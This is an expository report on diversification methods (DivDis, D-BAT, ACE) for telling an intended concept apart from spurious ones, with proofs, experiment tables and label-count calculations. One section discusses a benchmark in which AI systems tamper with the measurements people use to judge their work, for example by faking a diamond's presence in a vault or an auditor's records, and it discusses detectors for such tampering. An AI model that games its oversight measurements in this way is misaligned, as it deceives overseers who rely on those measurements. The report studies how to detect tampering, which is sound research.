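The result is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the critic disagrees with h at least as much as the correct labeling does, which unlabeled data cannot confirm. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this assumption is reasonable because the critic was chosen to contradict h and the correct labeling was not. But if the search missed the smile rule and found a critic that differed from h on only 2% of the images, the bound would be 2%, while h's error at r = 10% could be 10%.

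### Diverse classifiers that are all wrong

With DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, a person has to find the intended concept among the results, so it matters whether the alternative classifier follows a concept that people would recognize. This doesn't matter for a test or a bound. It remains to be explained why a search for disagreement should find the intended concept.

Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement between hypotheses doesn't guarantee that any of them is accurate. For N unlabeled inputs with two possible labels, they show in Proposition 2 that there is a set of 2N − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the inputs, yet none has an accuracy above 50%. With 1,024 images, this means 2,047 hypotheses can meet the diversity requirement without any of them doing better than random guessing.

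The case N = 4 shows how the construction works. Write each hypothesis as four digits, with 0 for each input it labels correctly and 1 for each error. The intended concept is 0000. The other seven are

0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111.

Each hypothesis gets at least two of the four labels wrong, and any two hypotheses differ in at least two labels. For larger N, Benoit and colleagues use the Hadamard code, a set of 2N strings of length N in which any two differ in at least half their positions. They transform the code so that one string becomes the intended labeling, and use the remaining 2N − 1 strings as the hypotheses.

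The proposition is stated without a condition on N, but it fails for N = 3, because at most four strings of length 3 can differ from one another in at least half their positions, and the proposition requires six. It holds whenever N is a power of two, so the exception doesn't weaken the argument for large datasets.

The proposition assumes that the hypothesis class contains every labeling of the deployment inputs. It shows that a bad set exists, but it doesn't show that an algorithm will find one. Real algorithms often do much better with only two classifiers. Benoit and colleagues conclude that this improvement comes from the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others.

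To see how much this matters, they combined DivDis and D-BAT with ten choices of architecture and pretraining. One dataset was a version of Waterbirds with complete confounding in the source data. On this they measured accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The other was Office-Home, which has 65 categories of household and office items in different visual styles. The gap between the best and second-best network was roughly 10 to 20 percentage points:

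| Dataset and method | Best network | Second-best network |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 70.5% | 49.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 79.2% | 61.9% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 70.7% | 55.9% |

No network was best on both datasets. The best network on Office-Home, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, reached only 22.7% on Waterbirds when used with DivDis. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was also a poor predictor of how well it would do.

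Diversification still helped greatly in some cases. On Waterbirds, the best network, a pretrained ResNet50, had a worst-group accuracy of only 30.1% after ordinary training. But on Office-Home, the best network already reached 75.9% without diversification, so D-BAT added just over 3 points.

Training more classifiers did not make up for a poor network, even though it gives the algorithm more chances to find the intended concept. Benoit and colleagues trained up to five with the second-best networks and saw no meaningful gain. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT classifier stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%. DivDis became worse with as many as 64 heads, possibly because averaging the penalty over so many pairs made it harder to optimize.

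### When a change of unlabeled data reverses the result

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labeled images fixed and reversed which network succeeded. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two groups of five as the intended labels. They also used two labelings that an earlier algorithm had found. A simple fully connected network (an MLP) tends to learn the first, and a ResNet18, an image network, tends to learn the second. The training data contained only images on which all three labelings agreed.

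D-BAT's first classifier therefore followed the discovered labeling that suited its network. The second had to contradict the first on unlabeled data, which came in two versions:

| Unlabeled data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred labeling is always the opposite of the intended one; ResNet18's matches it half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's preferred labeling is always the opposite; the MLP's matches it half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

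In the first version, contradicting the MLP's first classifier everywhere produces exactly the intended labels, while doing the same with ResNet18's produces labels that are right only half the time. In the second version, the two networks' results are swapped. Benoit and colleagues built these datasets to produce the effect, so it may rarely be this strong in practice. But a developer with only the labeled images could not have known which network to choose.

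The algorithms that fail in this way still find regular patterns that networks learn easily, but not the pattern people had in mind. Benoit and colleagues measured how consistently networks learn a labeling by training two networks on it from different starting values and comparing their outputs on new images. On CIFAR-10, the two networks agreed on 83% of images for the intended labels and 63% for random ones. For the labelings that D-BAT and DivDis found, they agreed on 82% and 81%, even though those labelings were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate.

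Pretraining greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. DivDis reached 28.9% with a ResNet50 trained from scratch and 81.3% with a network pretrained on ImageNet. D-BAT's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1%. People labeled ImageNet's images, and the labels include many kinds of birds, so some of the knowledge that let the algorithms find the bird concept probably came from those labels rather than from disagreement.

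### Do human concepts lie in low-density regions?

Daniels and colleagues reply that ACE favors natural concepts because it trains its heads to disagree confidently. Its temporary labels are always a definite "happy" or "sad", so training moves the chosen images away from each head's boundary. The boundaries then tend to settle where the network's internal representation contains few images. The researchers assume that human concepts also have their boundaries there, and appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts.

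If the assumption holds, it excludes most of the hypotheses in Proposition 2, because they would have to give different labels to nearly identical images. In the face-and-word example, only the four familiar rules would remain, as under the cluster assumption.

A comparison on the original Waterbirds images offers some support. With r̄ = 0.5 and only bird labels for training, the two ACE heads reached 92.8% accuracy on birds and 90.7% on backgrounds, while DivDis reached 91.0% and 72.9%. Daniels and colleagues used labeled test images to decide which head to count as the bird classifier. With r̄ = 0.1, ACE was no better than DivDis on birds and only slightly better on backgrounds, so its advantage doesn't come from confident disagreement alone.

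Daniels and colleagues' version of the toy task with points on a plane is weaker evidence because it satisfies the low-density assumption by design. They placed the points in four tight clusters to imitate two-valued features. Lee and colleagues had spread the points evenly over the quadrants, so no low-density gap distinguished the vertical or horizontal boundary from the other lines that fit the labels. The 20 heads they trained learned boundaries across the whole range of those lines.

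Even clear clusters don't guarantee the right concepts. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone is not always enough, because the heads may fit the source labels but disagree based on unrelated features. Suppose all the source images were taken indoors and half the deployment images outdoors. One head could classify every image by its word, while the other does the same indoors but outputs the opposite outdoors. Both fit every source label. On outdoor images, they disagree confidently and in both directions, so ACE's loss can be as low for this pair as for smile and word. If indoor and outdoor photographs form separate clusters, the boundary between them also lies in a low-density region. DivDis has the same problem, because the two outputs are independent when half the images are outdoors and the labels are balanced.

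To prevent this, Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for differences between the network's representations of source and deployment data. Such a penalty could discourage the heads from using the outdoor setting, which never appears in the source data. But conflicts between face and word are also absent from the source data, so the penalty would have to suppress information about the setting while preserving information about these conflicts.

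## How many separating inputs must the deployment data contain?

All the methods that train classifiers to disagree need deployment inputs on which the candidate concepts diverge. If each input has an independent probability r of being separating, the chance that n inputs include none is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance that n deployment inputs include at least one separating input, (1 − r)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, where r is the fraction of inputs that are separating. So n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), which is about 3/r for small r. That is 5 inputs at r = 50%, 29 at 10%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

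These counts can be far too low if the inputs aren't independent. Photographs, for instance, often come in groups from the same event. If face and word stay the same throughout each album of ten images, 300 images amount to only 30 independent draws. At r = 1%, the chance of seeing no conflict is then 74% instead of 5%.

### The rarer kind of conflict sets the cost

One separating input is often not enough. Narrowing the four face-and-word rules down to one requires inputs with both kinds of conflict, so the number of inputs needed depends on how often the rarer kind appears.

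This matters a lot in CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity photographs that Daniels and colleagues use. In its source data, every woman is blond and every man has dark hair. The deployment data add dark-haired women, who make up 49% of the images, and blond men, who make up 1%. Blond men are therefore only 2% of the separating inputs. At r = 10%, they would be 0.2% of all inputs, and it would take 1,497 images to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If blond men were as common as dark-haired women, 59 images would be enough.

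The table compares CelebA-CC with two other datasets. Waterbirds-CC is the version of Waterbirds with complete confounding. Multi-NLI-CC-Binary contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether they contradict each other. In its source data, all of the contradictory pairs and none of the others contain a negation word.

| Dataset | Rarer kind as a share of separating inputs | Inputs for a 95% chance of one at r = 10% | At r = 1% |
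|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 50% | 59 | 598 |
| Waterbirds-CC | 20% | 149 | 1,497 |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | 6% | 498 | 4,992 |
| CelebA-CC | 2% | 1,497 | 14,978 |

If the deployment data contains no blond men, the concepts "blond" and "blond woman" agree on every image. If it contains a few, and the labelers meant hair color, a classifier that follows "blond woman" would lose little average accuracy but would misclassify every blond man.

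### Seeing a conflict and learning from it

A person who already has hair color and gender in mind can learn something from a single photograph of a blond man, but a training algorithm that starts from pixels probably can't. A network can change its output for that photograph by reacting to a detail such as a red tie, without learning anything about hair.

To learn the concept, the network needs enough varied examples that hair color is easier to learn than a list of exceptions. The number depends on the network, and sample bounds based on VC dimension are too loose to be useful for large networks. For example, at r = 10%, a developer would need about 50,000 CelebA-CC images to expect 100 of them to show blond men.

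Training in small batches makes the rarer kind even harder to use. With 64 deployment images per batch, as in Daniels and colleagues' image experiments, only about 12% of batches would contain a blond man. By default, ACE with a lower bound of r̄ = 0.1 would look for three images of each kind in every batch, so it would usually give the temporary labels meant for blond men to photographs of other people.

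For this reason, Daniels and colleagues used the pooled variant of ACE, which selects the most likely disagreements of either kind, on their three unbalanced datasets. They also ran both variants on all six datasets, and the choice had a large effect. Separate selection worked better on the balanced datasets and pooled selection on the unbalanced ones. A developer would have to guess which case applies. Pooling also doesn't make blond men more common, so nearly all the images it selects could be dark-haired women.

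### Why more separating inputs can make things worse

Benoit and colleagues show that an algorithm can do better when r is below 1 than at r = 1, where all the inputs are separating, so the number of separating inputs is not all that matters. Their example uses points in a square and rules that divide the square with a straight line through its center.

The labeled points lie in the upper left quadrant, with label 0, and the lower right quadrant, with label 1. The intended rule gives 1 to the right half of the square. Another rule gives 1 to the lower half, and it fits the training labels equally well. The two rules disagree in the upper right and lower left quadrants. Benoit and colleagues assume that an existing classifier follows the lower-half rule, then work out which rule a new classifier learns if an algorithm trains it to differ from the existing one. For DivDis, they analyze a version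 that trains its classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does. Their Proposition 1 gives these results:

| Deployment points | New classifier with D-BAT | New classifier with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the two unlabeled quadrants (r = 1) | Right half, as intended | A diagonal line, halfway between the two rules |
| Spread evenly over all four quadrants (r = 0.5) | Upper half, the opposite of the existing classifier | Right half, as intended |

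D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the new classifier contradicts the existing one on every deployment point. At r = 1, both the right-half rule and the upper-half rule do this, but the upper-half rule gets every training label wrong, so D-BAT selects the right-half rule. At r = 0.5, half the deployment points lie in the labeled quadrants, where the existing classifier is correct, so any rule that contradicts it there also contradicts the training labels. The penalty is then lowest for the upper-half rule, because only that rule contradicts the existing classifier on every deployment point.

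The proof assumes that every predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. A single agreement makes D-BAT's penalty infinite, so Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT fails at r = 0.5 however little weight the penalty has. This conclusion follows only if the training loss stays finite for a wrong label. With the logarithmic loss that is standard for neural networks, a confident wrong label also makes the training loss infinite, and the comparison is undefined. The simulations don't rely on the proof's assumption. When Benoit and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same task, D-BAT misclassified training points at r = 0.75 and r = 0.5.

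For DivDis, the penalty is lowest when the two classifiers' outputs are independent. In this example, that means they disagree on exactly half the deployment points. The intended rule disagrees with the existing classifier on a share r of the points, so it meets this condition at r = 0.5. For r between 0.5 and 1, the new boundary makes an angle with the horizontal of

β = 90° − arctan((2r − 1)/r).

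This angle is 90° at r = 0.5, which matches the intended boundary, and falls to 56° at r = 0.75 and 45° at r = 1. The new classifier disagrees with the existing one on only half the deployment points when it should disagree on a share r, so its error rate on those points is r − 0.5, or 25% at r = 0.75 and 50% at r = 1.

D-BAT's failure at r = 0.5 comes from a shortcut in the algorithm. *Agree to Disagree* derives the method from a worst-case bound. If the correct rule fits the training labels, the existing classifier's error on the deployment data is at most its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits those labels. The new classifier should therefore be the rule that disagrees most with the existing one on the deployment data while still fitting the training labels. In the square, this is the intended rule whenever r is above zero.

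But D-BAT doesn't strictly require the new classifier to fit the training labels, so a large enough penalty for agreement can outweigh them. A small weight on the penalty reduces this risk. According to Daniels and colleagues, D-BAT's developers found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

### Digits, vehicles and celebrities

Benoit and colleagues then tested both algorithms on the images that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck. They trained a small convolutional network, varied how often the unlabeled images had the same pairings as the training data, and tested on images with random pairings. In each case they reported the more accurate of the trained classifiers.

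As in the square, D-BAT did best at r = 1 and DivDis at r = 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other values of r, and approached chance for both methods as r approached zero. The pattern was the same when coats and dresses replaced the vehicles. Training more classifiers did not make up for an unsuitable r, and neither did choosing the best penalty weight for each r using labeled validation images, which a developer might not have.

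In earlier work, Lee and colleagues reported that DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle task, where other methods were no better than chance. Their graph shows accuracy at different values of a "mix ratio", which describes the labeled source data but is easy to mistake for r. The mix ratio is 0 under complete confounding and 1 when the source data have the same distribution as the deployment data. The deployment data had random pairings throughout, so r was always about 0.5, the rate that suits DivDis best.

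On CelebA-CC, the effect of r was much smaller. Benoit and colleagues report these average accuracies for predicting hair color:

| Disagreement rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained one classifier at a time |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| r = 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| r = 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each algorithm was again best at its predicted rate, but moving between r = 1 and r = 0.5 changed accuracy by less than 2 points. With no separating inputs, accuracy fell by around 10 points or more. The exact proportion may therefore matter much less for ordinary photographs than for the digit-and-vehicle images. However, average accuracy can hide large errors on a small group such as blond men.

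### When do the true concepts minimize each penalty?

Daniels and colleagues give more general conditions for two concepts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of deployment inputs to which each concept gives label 1. If the concepts are independent, their disagreement rate is

r* = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

The converse also holds for two-valued labels, so the true concepts have zero mutual information exactly when r = r*. If half the faces smile and half the words are HAPPY, r* is 0.5. If 90% of the faces smile and 90% of the words are HAPPY, r* is 0.18. DivDis can therefore suit data with few conflicts, provided both labels are skewed toward the same class.

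The target can also shift, because changing the number of conflicts in CelebA-CC changes how many people are blond and how many are women. When Daniels and colleagues raised r from 0.1 to 1, r* rose from 0.40 to 0.96, and the two were equal only near 0.75.

D-BAT always requires a disagreement rate of 1, while ACE needs only a valid lower bound on that rate. For each kind of disagreement, the share of inputs that ACE selects must not exceed the true share of that kind.

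Suppose 1,000 images include 50 of each kind, so r is 10%, and the developer sets the bound at 50%. ACE then selects 250 images for each kind, at least 200 of them wrongly. A pair of classifiers that followed the smile and the word perfectly would have a high loss on those images, and training would push them away from the correct concepts. With a bound of 5%, ACE would select 25 images for each kind, and the same pair would have no loss. A developer who knows that at least 5% of images conflict, in roughly equal numbers of each kind, can therefore meet ACE's condition without knowing r.

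### Six datasets at five disagreement rates

To test these predictions, Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets with complete confounding. Three were simple and balanced: points on a plane, digits joined to vehicles, and digits joined to clothing. The others were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and Multi-NLI-CC-Binary. They set r to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, kept the ratio of the two kinds of conflict fixed, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They ran ACE with assumed lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

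They measured how accurately the two classifiers reproduced both concepts, and used labeled test data to decide which classifier to match with which concept. Averaged over the datasets, the results were as follows:

- **ACE with a bound of 0.1** was the best method at r = 0.1. Its accuracy fell as r increased.
- **ACE with a bound of 0.5** was the best method at r = 0.5 and above, but did poorly when r was below 0.5.
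- **DivDis** had its own best results at r = 0.5 and became less accurate on either side.
- **D-BAT** had its own best results at r = 1. Its median accuracy was low at every rate, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to datasets where neither concept is much easier to learn than the other.

Setting the bound too high hurt performance, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't predict the decline with a bound of 0.1, because that bound is valid at all five rates. That decline probably occurs because ACE trains on only a small part of the available disagreement when r is large. ACE therefore works best when its bound is valid and fairly close to r.

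Raising the bound gradually during training made a bound of 0.5 much less harmful at low r, but helped only slightly with a bound of 0.1. The damage from a high bound was also less clear on the three realistic datasets, where ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat the other methods in worst-group accuracy.

The pattern agrees with Benoit and colleagues' results for DivDis and D-BAT, which makes it more credible. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Daniels and colleagues developed ACE themselves and used only three seeds per setting. They also tuned each method's penalty weight at the datasets' original disagreement rates, mostly close to 0.5, which could disadvantage a method at other rates. D-BAT had to train two separate networks, each with half the usual number of passes through the data.

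None of these runs used an r below 0.1. If one image in a hundred conflicts, 299 images will probably include a conflict, but the experiments don't show whether any of the algorithms could learn the two concepts from such data.

### Estimating the disagreement rate without labels

How could a developer choose a bound for ACE without knowing r? Daniels and colleagues propose using the *validation loss*, which they compute on labeled source inputs and unlabeled deployment inputs that they kept out of training:

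1. Train ACE several times, with a different assumed lower bound each time.
2. Measure the validation loss for each bound.
3. Choose the highest bound before the loss rises substantially.

This can work because ACE averages its loss over the images it selects, so selecting more images doesn't automatically raise the loss. If 100 of 1,000 images conflict, two good classifiers can disagree confidently on the 50 images that a bound of 5% selects, or on the 100 at a bound of 10%. At 20%, ACE also has to select about 100 images whose face and word match. These look just like source images, which both classifiers have learned to label the same way, so the loss should rise.

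Daniels and colleagues varied the bound for the rarer kind of disagreement as well as the total, then fitted a smooth surface to the resulting losses. They tested this on four image datasets. The loss was a very strong signal of r on the two synthetic ones, which pair digits with vehicles or clothing, and a moderate signal on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

To choose a bound from this signal, they took the highest one whose loss was within the lowest 20th percentile. They acknowledge that they picked this cutoff ad hoc, using the true r and the accuracy on labeled test data, neither of which a developer would have. They haven't shown that it works on other datasets or networks. They also describe it elsewhere as 20% of the *range* of the validation loss, which could select a different bound. Even with a reliable cutoff, the method would require many training runs.

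Validation loss seems to be a good guide to ACE's accuracy when the bound is fixed, since the two were almost perfectly correlated in the same experiments. For DivDis and D-BAT, this correlation depended on r. Loss on the source data alone was a poor guide for DivDis and a misleading one for ACE, where lower source loss went with lower test accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that they could tune DivDis using source accuracy, but only tested this on the original Waterbirds and CelebA data, which contain labeled exceptions.

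Another difficulty is that the validation loss shows how often some pair of classifiers can disagree while fitting the source labels, but that pair may not be the face and word classifiers. Suppose half the deployment images are outdoors and a pair disagrees only on those. The loss might then stay low up to a bound of 50%, even if face and word conflicted in only 10% of the images.

Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabeled data with a disagreement rate that suits the algorithm, or combining the penalties of several algorithms according to an estimate of that rate. A developer who can recognize conflicts between the concepts could collect such data by hand, for example by searching for photographs of blond men. But the developer would already have to know both concepts, and could then label a few of those photographs instead.

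## What more is needed to know which concept was intended?

Suppose a method such as ACE has worked perfectly on the face-and-word images, so that one head classifies by the smile and the other by the word. The developers still don't know which head to deploy. If they swap the two heads, the source images get the same labels, the heads disagree on the same deployment images, and the training loss doesn't change. The random starting values determined which head learned the smile.

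Daniels and colleagues allow for this *exchange symmetry* in their problem statement by including an unknown function π that assigns each head to a concept. An algorithm can still select one head, perhaps because its outputs are more confident, but it would select the same head if the labelers had meant the other concept. In the paper's experiments on Waterbirds-CC, DivDis learned birds more accurately than backgrounds, although ordinary training favors backgrounds. Always deploying the concept that DivDis learned more accurately would have given developers a bird classifier even if they wanted to classify backgrounds.

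To break the symmetry, developers need information that would have been different if the labelers had meant the other concept.

### How many labels does it take?

If smile and word are the only candidates, one correct label for a conflicting image shows which was intended. With K candidates, the best image to label is one on which half of them output "happy" and half "sad", since either label eliminates half. If such an image exists at every step, about log₂ K labels leave a single candidate. No method can guarantee this with fewer labels, because L binary labels can distinguish at most 2ᴸ candidates.

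The four face-and-word rules need two labels, one for each unseen combination, and the 64 rules with background color as a third feature need six. But inputs that split the candidates evenly don't always exist. With even splits, finding the right one of the 990 single-point rules would take about 10 labels (log₂ 990). Because each label of 0 eliminates just one rule, it could take 989.

Labeling random images also takes more work. At r = 10%, with both kinds of conflict equally common, people have to label 30 images on average to see both kinds.

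Labelers also make mistakes. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. With one label for each unseen combination, developers would choose the wrong rule 19% of the time. If three people label each image and the majority decides, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. Six labels therefore reduce the risk of choosing the wrong rule to about 5.5%. This works only if the mistakes are independent. If all three people glance at the large lettering and never look at the mouth, they will make the same mistake, and asking a hundred people like them wouldn't help.

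### How DivDis picks inputs and heads

After training its heads to diverge, DivDis uses a few labels to select one. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. For each deployment input, add up the distances between the heads' predicted probabilities, over all pairs of heads.
2. Ask people to label the m inputs with the largest totals.
3. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

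If two heads assign "happy" probabilities of 0.97 and 0.04 to a smiling face with the word SAD on it, the distance is 0.93, so the image goes near the top of the list. An image with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 goes near the bottom. Lee and colleagues also tried labeling random inputs, which wastes labels on images where the heads agree but lets people do the labeling before training finishes.

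On the digit-and-vehicle images, one label chosen by disagreement was enough to find the better of two heads, while random selection worked with 32 labels. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues varied the number of labels from 4 to 128 and compared DivDis with two methods that train on the same number of labeled deployment images. One adds these images to the ordinary training data, and the other, Deep Feature Reweighting, uses them to retrain only the network's last layer. Even with randomly chosen images, DivDis used small numbers of labels much more effectively than either method.

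The next table gives accuracies with 16 labels, the default number for DivDis. CelebA-CC appears in four versions, each with a different pair of confounded attributes. Group DRO is an earlier method designed to improve performance on the worst-performing group. Neither Group DRO nor ordinary training used the 16 labels.

| Intended concept; confounded with | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DivDis, worst group | DivDis, average |
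|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird; background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| Open mouth; lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| Attractive; smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| Wavy hair; high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| Heavy makeup; big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% | 84.8% |

DivDis wins four of the five comparisons, mostly by a wide margin, but does worse than ordinary training on wavy hair. More labels probably wouldn't fix that, because DivDis uses labels only to choose a head. Once it has found the better one, extra labels have no effect.

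Using labels to select a head also helps little if the heads never diverged. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection procedure to an ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds-CC, its worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, against 34.8% without selection. The gain from DivDis was small on the collapsed-lung chest X-rays, where the confounding is natural and incomplete. For sick patients without a drain, AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one) rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737.

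Lee and colleagues also prove how many randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads that follow smile and word perfectly at r = 10%, Δ is 0.1 if the labelers meant one of those two, and the formula gives 877 labels for δ = 0.05. In this ideal case 29 random labels are enough, because a single conflicting image settles the choice. The formula is more relevant when both heads make errors of many kinds. It demands a huge number of labels when Δ is tiny, but choosing the second-best head then costs almost nothing.

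Selecting by disagreement may yield m inputs that all show the same kind of conflict. In the hair-and-gender version of CelebA-CC that Daniels and colleagues use, 98% of the separating images show dark-haired women. If the 16 selected images were a random sample of the separating ones, there would be a 72% chance that none showed a blond man. Without a blond man, the labels could rule out "woman" but couldn't distinguish "blond" from "blond woman". A developer who suspects this can group the images by which head outputs which label, then request labels for images from each group.

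### Showing a person the disagreements

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, re-created an apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. They trained an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated the training images perfectly, but when they ranked new images by how confidently it detected a tank, more of the images at the "tank" end showed no tank.

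Leask and colleagues' algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the training labels. They looked for the images on which the two classifiers disagreed most, and found one that only the first labeled "tank" and one that only the second did. They say this pair is enough to see that the second classifier is right. Their demonstration illustrates the method, but it is weak evidence that the method works in general because they published no accuracy figures or description of the algorithm.

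A person can choose between the classifiers just by recognizing whether each picture contains a tank, without noticing that the first classifier responds to brightness. That would be harder to work out because two photographs of forests also differ in their trees, camera angle and much else. The two pictures also aren't enough to establish that the second classifier detects tanks everywhere, because a rule that detects only large tanks might give the same two labels.

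Lee and colleagues inspected heads without deployment labels by using Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. On a source image with a digit and a vehicle, two DivDis heads gave the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew the vehicle was the intended feature could pick the right head from that one image. Lee and colleagues suggest a program could do the same wherever people have already outlined the relevant objects.

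To identify the intended concept from highlighted image regions, a person has to know where the intended feature is, and the competing features must be in different places. This works well for images joined side by side, but highlighting the mouth wouldn't distinguish "open mouth" from "lipstick". Highlighting also wouldn't distinguish OR from AND, since both depend on the face and the word.

### When the candidates can differ in only one direction

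Sometimes nobody can label the separating inputs. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies AI systems that might interfere with the measurements people use to judge the systems' work. In one dataset, each input is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. A program can remove the diamond and tamper with the measurements, for instance by replacing the function that prints the description.

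The two obvious candidate concepts are "the diamond is still in the vault" and "all three measurements are positive". They always agree on the source data, a *trusted* set of simple programs. On the *untrusted* set, they disagree whenever the diamond is gone but all the measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives. They call cases where the measurements are all positive and the diamond is still there real positives.

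If the diamond is still in the vault, the measurements are almost always positive. One of the two unseen combinations, a diamond with negative measurements, is therefore nearly absent. This reduces the four possible rules to two, because "diamond AND measurements" becomes the same as "diamond" and the OR rule becomes the same as "measurements". Wherever these two rules differ, the intended one outputs "no diamond". Developers who know this can identify the intended rule without a label, and they can know it without understanding any of the untrusted programs.

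Daniels and colleagues used this to break the symmetry between ACE's heads. They kept only the part of the loss that rewards the first head for outputting "no diamond" where the second outputs "all measurements positive", which makes the first head the intended one by design. They set ACE's lower bound on disagreement to 10%, roughly the share of fake positives in the untrusted data, and didn't give ACE the measurements for untrusted programs.

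They also tested it on stories that the language model GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In these stories, the measurements are what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. The score for both datasets is the probability that a classifier ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE and DivDis with three other methods:

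- **Training on the trusted set** is a baseline that learns only from the simple cases.
- **Predicting the measurements** is a baseline that scores each input by how likely all its measurements are to be positive.
- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a classifier to distinguish untrusted inputs whose measurements contradict each other from trusted inputs.

The probe had the highest score on both datasets, 0.985 for the diamond and 0.961 for the stories, averaged over eight runs. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond and clearly beat both baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Roger and colleagues earlier measured lower scores for the probe, 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect the gap comes from the two studies starting with different networks, and warn against comparing the results directly.

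The probe depends on tampering that partly fails. It learns from the 15% of untrusted programs in the diamond training data that have both positive and negative measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods like ACE could help if an AI were sophisticated enough never to produce such mixed measurements. That is plausible, but the benchmark starts from a network that can already predict the measurements, including tampered ones. If ACE started from such a network, it may have benefited indirectly from measurements that its own training left out.

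A high score also doesn't show that the first head detects diamonds, because it could detect tampering instead. Knowing the direction doesn't help, since both kinds of detector would label every fake positive as negative. They disagree when a program tampers with a measurement but the diamond is still there. Roger and colleagues deliberately left such programs out of the validation data because either detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. Someone who needed to know where the diamond was would still have to tell the two detectors apart.

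### When none of the heads follows the intended concept

DivDis always returns a head, even if none is good. If two heads disagree on all 16 selected inputs, their accuracies on those inputs add up to 100%, so one of them must score at least 50%. Even if the intended labels were unrelated to either head's predictions, the better head would score about 60% on average. Developers should therefore look at the returned head's accuracy as well as its rank.

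A high score can be misleading too. Suppose the labelers meant the OR rule, but one head follows the smile and the other follows the word. If all the selected images show smiling faces with SAD, the smile head scores 100%. If half instead show unsmiling faces with HAPPY, both heads score 50%, which shows that something is wrong.

How likely is it that the intended concept is missing? Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, which show a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four predicted the label perfectly in the source data. For each picture type, they report the best accuracy of any head:

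| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis with 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis with 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper limit from Lee and colleagues | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

If the labelers had meant the vehicle, the best head would have been barely better than guessing, so no number of labels could have selected a good one. Vehicles were hard to recognize even for the best possible classifier, because the pictures were only 8 by 8 pixels. But even with one head for each feature, DivDis found only the digit reliably.

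The heads can also share a mistake, which labeling only the inputs they disagree on will never reveal. CAL has the same problem when its hypothesis class lacks the intended concept. Developers can check for such mistakes by also labeling a random sample of deployment inputs after choosing the head. If the head gets 59 of 59 right, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 5%. For an error rate below 1%, it must get 299 of 299 right.

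### When people disagree or never decided

Labelers may not already know which concept they intend, although this report has so far assumed that they do and that the developers have to find it out. People who labeled only smiling faces with the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces with the word SAD may never have thought about a smiling face with the word SAD. When they see one, they may have to decide then how to label it. Developers can still act on that label if the person who chose it has the authority to decide.

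If 60% of people would label such an image "happy" and 40% "sad", a majority of three gives "happy" about 65% of the time. More votes bring that closer to 100%, which makes the answer look certain even though opinion is still divided. Developers who model disagreement as random labeling error would treat the minority as mistaken, when those people may want a different concept. The picture library that wants OR and the advertiser who wants AND are both right about their own needs, and each could use a separate classifier. Developers can look for this by checking whether the same people consistently give the minority answer, since random errors would be spread across everyone.

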